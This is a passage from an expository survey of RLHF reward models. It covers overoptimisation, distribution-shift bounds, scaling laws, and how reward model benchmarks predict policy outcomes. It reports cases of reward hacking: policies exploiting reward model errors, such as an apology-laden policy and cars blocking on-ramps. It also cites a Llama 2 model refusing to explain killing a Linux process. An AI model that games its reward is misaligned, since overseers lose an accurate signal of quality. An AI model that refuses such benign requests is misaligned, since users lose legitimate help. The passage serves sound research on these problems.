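Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on how much a reward model's errors can matter after the policy changes. Suppose the true reward $r^*$ and the learned reward $\hat r$ both lie between 0 and 1. Write $D_{\text{train}}$ for the distribution of prompts and responses from which the reward model's training data came, and $D_\pi$ for the distribution that the trained policy produces. Then

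$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{D_\pi}[\hat r-r^*]\big|\;\le\;\mathcal{C}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\big[(\hat r-r^*)^2\big]},\qquad \mathcal{C}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{train}}}\!\left[\Big(\frac{D_\pi}{D_{\text{train}}}\Big)^{2}\right]}.$$

The left side is the amount by which the reward model misjudges the policy's average reward. The square root on the right is the typical size of its errors on the training distribution, and the coverage coefficient $\mathcal{C}$ limits how much the change of policy can magnify them. The bound comes from rewriting the average over $D_\pi$ as a weighted average over $D_{\text{train}}$ and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two factors' root-mean-squares.

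In the two-answer example about the South African president, training raised the share of Ramaphosa answers from 10 per cent to 45 or 86 per cent, depending on $\beta$. If the reference policy supplied the labelled responses, $\mathcal{C}$ is about 1.5 at 45 per cent and 2.7 at 86 per cent. A typical error of 0.1 could become an average error of up to 0.15 or 0.27. If training made the policy always give a response that the reference policy wrote once in a million times, $\mathcal{C}$ would be 1,000, and the bound would be useless because the rewards differ by at most 1.

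Labelling more responses from the old policy can reduce the typical error but doesn't change $\mathcal{C}$. Tang and colleagues also show that $\mathcal{C}$ is at most the product of one factor for the change in prompts and another for the change in how the policy answers them. If users start asking about new subjects, labelling responses on those subjects reduces the first factor. The second factor depends on whether the labelled responses resemble what the trained policy writes.

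The bound also helps to explain why pooling worked for Wolf and colleagues. If a share $\lambda$ of the labelled responses came from a policy and the prompts come from the same distribution, the ratio $D_\pi/D_{\text{train}}$ cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, so $\mathcal{C}$ is at most $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$. After four rounds of pooling, each of the four policies has supplied a quarter of the data, and $\mathcal{C}$ is at most 2 for all of them. With only the latest labels, $\mathcal{C}$ is 1 for the latest policy but may be enormous for the reference policy. The next training run starts from the reference policy and moves away from it, so the reward model needs to be reliable all along the way.

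All of this concerns the worst case. A large $\mathcal{C}$ allows a large error but doesn't make one likely, and a reward model that had learned what people value might stay accurate on unfamiliar text. Developers also can't calculate the right side from ordinary labels, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge, because it requires the true rewards.

### Adapting without any new labels

An intermediate option between reweighting old labels and collecting new ones is to train the reward model on new responses without preference labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) does this with a method called DIAL, which uses labelled comparisons from a source domain, such as English, and unlabelled text from a target domain, such as Korean. One part of the network, the critic, learns to distinguish the two domains using the network's internal representations. The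 rest of the network learns to make those representations indistinguishable across domains while still predicting the source-domain preferences. If this succeeds, the features the reward model uses to identify a good English answer should also be present in a good Korean one.

Their theoretical argument says that the error on the target is at most

$$\epsilon_{\text{source}}+\tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1,$$

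where $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, and $K$ limits how quickly the score can change from one response to a similar one. DIAL tries to make both terms small. But the argument works only if people prefer the same things in both domains. If target responses looked almost exactly like source responses and people's preferences between them were reversed, both terms would be small and the reward model would be wrong about nearly every target pair.

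DIAL works well where that assumption is reasonable. When Wu and Choudhury trained on English answers from Reddit and tested on Korean, Thai and Chinese translations, DIAL raised average accuracy from 62.1 to 66.1 per cent, about the same as training on labels in the target languages. With ten labelled safety comparisons and 130,000 unlabelled examples, it raised accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent. It did much worse at transferring from short fragments of argument to whole student essays. Its scores there had a rank correlation of 0.56 with human ratings, no better than simpler methods and far below the 0.86 achieved by training on essay labels.

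Wu and Choudhury tested changes of language, style and difficulty, but not the change that comes from optimising a policy against the reward model, which might be much harder to handle. A Korean translation differs from its English original mostly in ways that don't affect its quality, but an optimised policy's responses may differ from the labelled ones because they contain more padding, repetition or whatever else the reward model overrates. A network trained to treat both sets of responses alike could learn to ignore those features. Unlabelled responses show how the policy has changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change is an improvement.

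### Why successive reward models have no common scale

When developers retrain a reward model, they cannot compare the policy's new score with its score from the last round because, as Liu and colleagues point out, pairwise data identify only differences between rewards. In the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, every reward model also began with a new, randomly initialised output layer. If a policy averages 1.2 under the first reward model and 2.0 under the second, it may have improved, stayed the same or got worse. To find out, developers would have to score old and new responses with the same reward model, which should be reliable for both.

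The scale of the score can change as well as its zero point, because the scale depends on how noisily the annotators choose between responses. If the annotators change between rounds, a policy trained with the same $\beta$ can move further from its reference in some rounds than in others.

Differences in scale and offset also affect attempts to combine reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the models trained so far, and also tried taking the lowest one. If one model's score gaps are four times as wide as another's, it dominates the average. If one model's scores are all 20 points lower, its score is nearly always the minimum, so the other models rarely have any effect. Before comparing the proxy and gold models, Wolf and colleagues standardised the scores so that reward functions that rank policies the same way would count as equal.

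Standardising can correct for a different zero or unit, but not for disagreement between the models about which response is better. Under misspecification, they may disagree even with unlimited data. When C makes up a third of the policy's responses, the fitted scores rank B first and C last. Training the policy on those scores makes C rarer, and once it falls below a fifth, a reward model fitted to the new responses ranks A first.

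## What has changed when the score rises and quality falls

Refitting a reward model can change which response it ranks first, but overoptimisation can happen without refitting, in a single training run against a frozen reward model. Each response's score then stays the same throughout. One explanation is that the reward model misscored some responses from the start, and training made those responses common. The other is that the score was a good guide to the quality of the policy's original responses but stopped being one as the policy's responses changed.

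### Four responses and one frozen score

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, with the true values and scores in the following table. The reward model scores A, B and D correctly but overrates C, which the reference policy produces 1% of the time.

| Response | True value | Score | Reference policy | Optimum at $\beta=1$ | Optimum at $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 50% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
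| B | 2 | 2 | 19% | 45.7% | 25.5% |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1% | 6.5% | 73.3% |
| D | −1 | −1 | 30% | 3.6% | under 0.001% |

The last two columns come from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. At $\beta=1$, multiplying each reference probability by the exponential of the score gives 1.359, 1.404, 0.201 and 0.110. Dividing each of these by their sum, 3.074, gives the new probabilities. At $\beta=0.25$ the exponents are four times as large, and C's factor of $e^{12}$ is large enough to make it the most common response.

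| | Reference policy | $\beta=1$ | $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the reference | 0 | 0.39 | 3.18 |
| Mean score | 0.61 | 1.52 | 2.72 |
| Mean true value | 0.58 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| Ranking accuracy | 97.8% | 80% | 1.6% |
| Correlation of score with true value | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.94 |

The accuracy row gives the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly when we draw two responses from the policy and discard pairs of identical responses. The reward model gets only two pairs wrong, A with C and B with C, and both are rare at the start. At $\beta=0.25$, about 94 per cent of the pairs consist of B and C, so the reward model is nearly always wrong.

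The last row determines when quality starts to fall. Write $\lambda=1/\beta$, $r$ for the score and $V$ for the true value. A small increase in $\lambda$ changes the probability of each response in proportion to $\pi(y)$ times the difference between its score and the mean score, so

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[rV]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[V]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi}(r,V).$$

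Mean true value rises as long as score and true value are positively correlated among the current policy's responses, and stops rising when the correlation reaches zero. Here the correlation reaches zero at a $\beta$ of about 0.65, where mean true value peaks at 1.40.

### Two readings of the same numbers

If the score is read as a measurement of preference, the error existed before training began. C's score was already 3 points too high, and a developer could have discovered this by asking people to compare C with A. The reward model predicts that 88 per cent will prefer C, but if the true values are on the Bradley–Terry scale, 73 per cent will prefer A. Training changed only how often C appears. Accuracy fell because the policy now produces mostly pairs that the reward model had ranked wrongly from the start.

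*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem in terms of a proxy gap, which is the true value minus the score. This gap depends on the prompt and the response but not on any policy. A case from Huang and colleagues fits the definition well. Their reward model had learned from its own training data to give high scores to responses containing apologies, and the policy later exploited this.

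On the other reading, a score means what one can infer from it. Among the reference policy's responses, those scoring 2 or more have an average true value of 1.9 and the rest average 0.25, so a high score is excellent evidence of quality. At $\beta=0.25$, responses scoring 2 or more average 0.52, while the rest, which are almost all A, average 1.0. A high score is now evidence that a response is worse than the alternatives, so on this reading its meaning has reversed although the number hasn't changed. The meaning of apologies may have changed in the same way, if they came with careful answers in the labelled data but with any kind of answer once the policy learned to apologise.

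Wang and colleagues also describe the change this way. They say that high scores accompany real quality early in training, but strong optimisation moves the policy into regions where the evaluator had little training data and its score is no longer a reliable proxy for quality. The two descriptions are compatible, and they give the same numbers in the four-response example.

The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the score for C is wrong regardless of the policy, a developer can look for responses like C before training, correct their scores, and use the corrected reward model with any policy. If the score means something only relative to a policy, tests on the reference policy's responses stop being valid as training proceeds, so the developer has to keep testing or keep the policy close to the reference policy.

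Successful optimisation nearly guarantees a rising average score, so the training curve doesn't show whether quality is rising, level or falling. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the best attainable proxy value can't fall when the policy is allowed to move further from its starting point. Every policy allowed under the tighter limit is still allowed under the looser one.

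### How gold scores rise and fall

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of the fall in quality. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In each pair of responses, they labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained most of the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised against each proxy while recording the gold score.

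They described the results in terms of $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for the two methods. In both formulas, $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the later decline. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=a/2b$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

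Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores for $n$ up to 60,000. Selecting the best of $n$ responses corresponds to a divergence of $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so the data reached a divergence of about 6 and the predictions reached about 10. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. In reinforcement learning, $a$ was about the same for all sizes, and $b$ shrank as the reward model grew.

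Gao and colleagues' explanation of the constants partly supports each reading. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects partly for noise. If the gold score and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. The proxy exaggerates the gain, but the gold score never falls, so noise of this kind can't explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those the reward model learned from, such as answers much longer than any in its training data.

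That explanation involves the policy moving away from its starting point, but movement alone isn't enough to make quality fall as the score rises. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds divergence without affecting either score. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same proxy score, while the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both methods. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence and acted like stopping training early. The point at which a reward model stops working therefore depends on which responses the policy has moved towards, not on a fixed distance.

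### Do larger policies exploit a reward model more?

Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started with better responses and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. If a score's reliability depended strongly on the policy, we would expect the more capable policy to find the score's weaknesses sooner.

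This is evidence against a strong dependence on policy size. But the test is narrow, because the two policies came from the same family and had been fine-tuned on the same human demonstrations, so they probably wrote similar kinds of response. Gao and colleagues suggest that the larger policy may just have imitated the demonstrations more accurately. Policies that differed in style or training data could have diverged more.

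In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies of four sizes to write stories, using 4-billion-parameter language models to judge pairs of stories. A 32-billion-parameter judge served as the gold standard. When the training judge reasoned in writing before giving its verdict, the gold ratings of larger policies peaked earlier. The two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. When the training judge gave only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings and didn't show this early peak.

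The same judge can therefore stop being useful at different times for different policies, but this depends on the judge. These results are also only roughly comparable with the earlier finding, because Gao and colleagues measured the peak by divergence, while these peaks are measured in training steps, and a larger policy might move further in each step. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data don't establish why.

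The gold judge has limits too. It was trained on votes on stories that people had written, and it agreed with held-out votes 79 per cent of the time, but nobody checked it against human judgements of the trained policies' stories. In one of the settings with verdict-only judges, 94 per cent of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. A reader who saw several of these stories would probably penalise the repetition more than the gold judge did.

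### Preference data and the safe amount of optimisation

A reward model that is larger or trained on more data should allow more optimisation before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped, but couldn't fit a clean scaling law to the effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives such a law from a simple selection problem.

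In their model, each possible response has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A fraction $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. The reference policy chooses among the suitable responses without knowing their rewards, so it earns $\mu$ on average. An informed policy sees $M$ comparisons and may diverge from the reference by at most $K$. Its average gain $\Delta$ over the reference then satisfies

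$$\Delta\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The formula combines two separate limits, and each has a short proof.

1. The divergence limit uses a standard inequality: for any function $f$, its average under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the second. Take $f$ to be $t$ times the reward's excess over $\mu$, where $t$ is any positive number. For the uninformed reference policy, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. This gives $\Delta\le K/t+t\sigma^2/2$, and the best choice of $t$ turns the right side into $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
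2. The data limit comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which on average $2pM$ suit the prompt. The data reveal nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. The policy can at best find the highest reward among the responses it has data on, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws exceeds $\mu$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

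Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons that includes every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which reveals their whole order. The resulting gain is within a constant factor of the upper bound, even when the labels contain Bradley–Terry noise.

They conclude that the permitted divergence should grow like $\log(pM)$. If 1 per cent of responses suit a given prompt, this quantity is 3.4 for 3,000 comparisons and 8.0 for 300,000. A hundred times as much data supports only 4.6 more units of divergence and raises the ceiling on the gain from 2.9 to 4.2 standard deviations. These figures illustrate the trend and are not settings to copy, because the theory gives the growth rate but not the constants, and nobody knows $p$ for a real language model.

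To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and recorded the highest gold score each one reached under best-of-$n$, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in those peaks, compared with 80.3 per cent for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1 per cent for $M$. A line in $\log M$ did about as well, at 99.0 per cent, and fitted slightly better than $\sqrt{\log M}$ when the labels were noisy. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. The safest conclusion is that returns to preference data diminish very quickly.

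The same reference policy generated both the labelled responses and the test responses, so the experiments don't test whether a score depends on the policy. Aouad and colleagues reweighted that policy's samples or selected from them and didn't train a policy, so their method couldn't produce responses that the reference policy would almost never generate.

The ideal proxy in the proof scores each response at its expected true reward, given the comparisons. A response that nobody has compared gets the average, $\mu$. If a policy chooses responses using only those comparisons, its mean proxy score equals its mean true reward in expectation, however far optimisation moves it. More optimisation eventually stops helping, but it never makes the responses worse on average than the score indicates. In the four-response example, a reward model of this kind with no evidence about C would have given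 C an average score, not the highest one.

This is the best theoretical support I know of for the view that overoptimisation is an error in the score. A score that allowed properly for missing evidence would keep its meaning under every such policy. But the result holds only if the assumed distribution of rewards is right, and even the gold scores in the experiments weren't normally distributed within a prompt. Real reward models also don't adjust their scores for missing evidence.

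### Reward hacking as a lost correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a starting policy, called the base policy. A score is a proxy for the true reward if the two are positively correlated on the base policy's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

In one example, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic in a simulator. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives roughly normally. A policy trained to raise average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway sped up, and the cars on the ramps stopped completely.

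The definition is less strict than the unhackability condition, which a score fails if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward. It also excludes scores that were never useful, such as the negated true reward. In the four-response example, the score is a very good proxy under the reference policy, with a correlation of 0.96. The policy at $\beta=0.25$ hacks it, because mean true value has dropped from 0.58 to 0.52. The policy at $\beta=1/3$ is well past the peak, but its mean true value of 0.97 is still above the starting value, so it has overoptimised without hacking. If a developer took the policy at $\beta=0.25$ as the reference policy, the correlation would be −0.94, and the same four scores wouldn't count as a proxy.

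Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee from this definition. Let $\rho$ be the correlation under the base policy, let $\Delta_V$ and $\Delta_r$ be the changes in mean true value and mean score, and let $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_r$ be the standard deviations under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_V}{\sigma_V}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_r}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{base}}}\right]-1.$$

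The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved, but it penalises large increases in the probability of rare responses much more heavily than KL divergence does. At $\beta=1$, $\chi^2$ is 0.92, and true value rises by 0.74, compared with a minimum gain of 0.63 under the bound. At $\beta=0.25$, $\chi^2$ is 53, nearly all of it from C, and true value falls by 0.058, close to the maximum loss of 0.061 under the bound.

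In Laidlaw and colleagues' language model experiment, a larger reward model stood in for the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37 on it, and training without a penalty reduced that to 9.16. With the best settings, training with a KL penalty raised the score to 16.81, and training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The difference between the penalties is small compared with the variation between runs. They didn't train a policy directly on the larger model for comparison, because they found that enough optimisation could hack that model too.

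The definition fits the view that a score's meaning depends on the policy, since the correlation depends on both the score and the policy. The proof, however, keeps each response's score and true value fixed and changes only how often each response occurs. So a developer can accept the definition and still believe that C's score was wrong from the start.

### When hardly any movement is enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty fails to offer safety for some kinds of error, although it seems to offer it on either reading. The paper writes the score as true value plus error, and the result depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows.

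If scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$, so these responses contribute at least $c$ to the average score. The divergence is roughly $c/t$ times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased, and with heavy tails this shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

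For example, suppose the average score is zero and the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. One response in a trillion then scores above 10,000. A policy that writes such responses one time in a thousand raises its average score by at least 10 points, at a KL divergence of only 0.02. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average by no more than 0.2. If true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence can hardly change it, so the extra 10 points are almost all error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

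They also prove that quality can keep improving as the policy moves further from the reference. If error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then mean true value under the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

These results show that a score's meaning depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed and how they relate to true value, not simply on how far the policy moves. In the heavy-tailed case, 999 responses in 1,000 are unchanged and ranking accuracy on the policy's responses is almost the same, yet the average score is almost useless as a measure of quality. In the light-tailed case, the policy can move any distance without harm. One could still blame movement and argue that KL divergence is the wrong measure of it. In the example with the threshold of 10,000, the chi-squared divergence is about a million,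 so the penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend would have ruled that policy out.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with Starling 7B, a reward model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence was about 2 points above an ordinary response, but Llama was so unlikely to write it that a policy using it 1 per cent of the time would have had a divergence of 13 from Llama and raised the average score by about 0.02. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so rare responses with much higher scores may exist.

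If ordinary reward models have light-tailed errors, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value aren't independent. Even if errors average zero at every level of quality, this dependence can make selecting for high scores reduce true value. Suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad responses but erratic for mediocre ones. The highest scores will then mostly go to overrated mediocre responses, and selecting for them brings mean true value back towards the middle. The four-response example has this kind of dependence, since its only large error belongs to C, a response of below-average value.

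### An observation that would separate the readings

Both readings predict the same curve of proxy and gold scores, so no such curve can show which is right. The useful test is whether one correction works for every policy. Developers would collect many human labels on responses from the reference policy, the policy at its best and the overoptimised policy. They would then fit one reward model to all the labels, and a separate reward model of the same size to each policy's labels.

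If the joint model ranks each policy's responses about as well as the separate models do, the original score was wrong about particular texts, and better data could have corrected it in advance. Lowering C's score from 3 to 0 is such a correction because it makes the score right for all three policies in the example. If the joint model can improve on one policy's responses only by getting worse on another's, no single score from that class of reward models works well for every policy. The score then depends on the policy, as happens under misspecification, and more labels can't remove that dependence.

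The closest evidence is that pooling labels across iterations works in iterated RLHF. This slightly favours the error reading, but those labels came from a gold model rather than from people.

Using a gold model also assumes that the true value of a response stays the same while the policy changes. A frozen gold model gives a text the same score whatever else the policy writes, but people may not. An opening line that pleases a reader once may annoy the same reader when nearly every story begins with it. Researchers could test this by showing the same pair of responses to two groups of people, one that has just read a sample from the reference policy and one that has just read a sample from the optimised policy. If the two groups choose differently, the change in the policy has changed what people prefer, and a score that was right for a response at the start can be wrong for it later.

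## Whether a reward model can be tested without the policy it will train

The four responses in the earlier example form six pairs, and the reward model ranks four of those pairs correctly. A developer who tested it once on each pair would report an accuracy of 67 per cent. Its accuracy was 97.8 per cent on pairs drawn from the reference policy and 1.6 per cent on pairs drawn from the policy at $\beta=0.25$. The accuracy changes only because each test uses a different mixture of pairs, so a developer who doesn't know the policy can't choose the right mixture.

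If scores measure preference, one good set of test comparisons should be enough to rank reward models for any policy. But if a score's usefulness depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Most experiments so far have used a single policy, so they show how well a fixed test predicts the results of training that policy, but not whether the ranking would change for a different one.

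### Fixed comparisons and trial training

The usual test is ranking accuracy. Researchers collect prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and count how often the reward model scores the better one higher. The test doesn't require training a policy, and anyone can repeat it on another reward model. RewardBench, the leaderboard from which Christian and colleagues took most of their reward models, works this way.

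The alternative is indirect evaluation, which means training a policy on the reward model and judging what the policy writes. This measures what developers care about, but it takes a lot of computation and, as Gleave and colleagues objected, a bad result may be caused by the training algorithm. The result also depends on the network, the amount of computation and many smaller settings. Changing the reward model can also change the training procedure. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe, in which PPO initializes its value function, the network that predicts how much reward a response will receive, from the reward model.

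Trial training can also repeat the labellers' mistakes. If labellers prefer confident answers, whether or not the answers are correct, the reward model learns this preference, the policy becomes more confident, and people with the same preference judge that it has improved.

### Objective mismatch

In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the underlying problem objective mismatch. The term comes from a branch of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Better predictions on average don't guarantee better choices, because the remaining errors may occur in the situations that matter most for the task.

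RLHF has three objectives, and progress on one may not bring progress on the others. Developers train the reward model to agree with labelled comparisons, train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and judge the result by something else, such as standard tests or users' opinions. Lambert and Calandra say nobody has proved that success at each stage brings success at the next, though developers tend to assume it does. One of their examples of a mismatch is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. They also warn that developers make a mismatch more likely when they spend extra computation searching for training runs with steadily rising reward.

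Their paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own. Its argument is also compatible with reading the score as a measurement, since accuracy could fail to predict later results just because the test comparisons were unrepresentative. Reward models at the time typically agreed with at most 60 to 75 per cent of held-out labels, and it was unclear how much of the disagreement came from noisy labels and how much from errors by the models.

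### What accuracy predicted in 2024

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well accuracy predicts the results of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination they calculated how much of the available improvement the proxy delivered:

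$$\frac{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{proxy}})-J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}{J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_{\text{gold}})-J_{\text{gold}}(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J_{\text{gold}}$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies were optimised with identical settings, one for the proxy and one for the gold model. A value of 1 means that optimising for the proxy raised the gold score as much as optimising for the gold model did, and a negative value means that optimising for the proxy lowered the score.

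Accuracy on RewardBench's comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this quantity for best-of-$n$ and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models usually gave better results, but those with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

Their analysis of a simple case helps to explain why. As in the explanation by Gao and colleagues, the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, the accuracy $A$ alone determines $d$, the average gain in gold score per extra point of proxy score:

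$$d=\sin^2\!\big(180^\circ\,(A-\tfrac12)\big).$$

An accuracy of 60 per cent gives a $d$ of about 0.1, 75 per cent gives 0.5, and 90 per cent gives 0.9. If reward models erred only in this way, a developer would need to know only the accuracy. The actual results included outliers far from this relationship. With one gold model, the gold score hardly fell even under strong best-of-$n$ selection. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, although some of the accuracies were similar. Accuracy measures how often a reward model errs, but the outcome also depends on whether the errors favour responses that optimisation makes common, like C in the four-response example.

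Wen and colleagues also examined whether the test responses should come from the policy. They built each test set from one language model's responses. If a test has to match its policy, the set of responses from Llama 3 8B, their starting policy, should have predicted best. For best-of-$n$, it had the lowest correlation, 0.64, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for the others. It had the highest correlation for PPO, 0.65 compared with 0.53 to 0.61, but its advantage over the original RewardBench responses was within the margin of error.

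This is evidence against policy-specific tests, although the responses all came from the policy before training, and the worry is mostly about what it writes later. The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. For best-of-$n$, tests predicted best when they compared middling responses with poor ones. For PPO, which optimised the policy harder, tests predicted best when they compared very good responses with middling ones. A fixed test can include both kinds of pair, but deciding which results to trust requires knowing how hard the policy will be optimised.

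A reward model's calibration, meaning how closely its predicted percentages match actual choices, had almost no relation to the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-$n$ and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense because doubling every score distorts the percentages without changing which response best-of-$n$ selects, and the PPO runs had no KL penalty, which doubling would have weakened relative to the reward. Researchers can check without any policy that a 2-point gap means the higher-scoring response is chosen 88 per cent of the time, but this doesn't help much in predicting the result of training.

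### Ten reward models and ten policies

Researchers could test whether the ranking depends on the policy by training several policies with each of several reward models. Lu and colleagues ran such an experiment with questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They made ten policies by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on different numbers of answers, up to 10,000. They also made ten reward models by training on up to 100,000 comparisons. They then ran PPO on every pairing and had GPT-4 rate the resulting answers from 1 to 10.

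Better policies and better reward models generally gave better results up to a point, after which improving either one brought no further gain. Lu and colleagues focus on this saturation and don't analyse whether the ranking of the reward models changed with the policy. Their experiment would be a weak test of that anyway. The reward models shared a base model and differed mainly in how much data they were trained on, so their ranking would probably be much the same for every policy.

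The researchers looked for a cause of the saturation. They took answers to 1,000 questions from the policies ranked first and fifth, and asked people with expertise in computer science which answer was better. The best reward model disagreed with these experts about 40 per cent of the time, and building the reward model from Llama 2 models with 13 or 70 billion parameters made no difference. The same reward model had consistently told good answers from bad ones in the dataset, which suggests that it was less reliable on the policies' own output. But two fairly good policies often write answers of similar quality, and people would disagree about many of those pairs too.

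Lu and colleagues then proposed a measure, SEAM, that includes the policy explicitly. For each prompt, they collect bad responses and calculate

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\epsilon(y),$$

where $\epsilon(y)$ is how far the reward model scores a bad response $y$ above a good one, or zero if it scores it below. An error counts for more if the policy is more likely to write the response (in practice, they adjust the probabilities for length). Dropping the worst fifth of the training prompts by this kind of measure improved the trained policies by about 4.5 per cent, while dropping a random fifth had no significant effect.

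The least useful bad responses were adversarial ones, which an algorithm had altered to fool the reward model. The policy gave each of their tokens a typical probability of around one in 10,000, compared with about one in six for the most useful kind, which GPT-4 wrote. The reward model's errors on text the policy would almost never write had little bearing on training. However, the worst fifth of prompts was much the same for different pairings of policy and reward model. Between three such pairings, the overlap was 64 to 72 per cent, when chance would give 20, though the models were closely related.

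### RewardBench 2 and the lineage effect

Earlier benchmarks often took their prompts from the same tests that developers later used to judge policies, so a benchmark could seem to predict a policy's results partly because it shared prompts with those tests. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *RewardBench 2* by using mostly unpublished requests from real users and checking for overlap with twenty common tests. In most of the benchmark, the reward model must score one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time instead of 50. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

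Malik and colleagues tested what these scores predict by having 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an openly available fine-tuned model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the chosen responses' scores on those tests. The benchmark's own responses came from 20 language models and weren't chosen to resemble Tulu's, so this is the best evidence that a fixed test can be useful without being designed for a particular policy.

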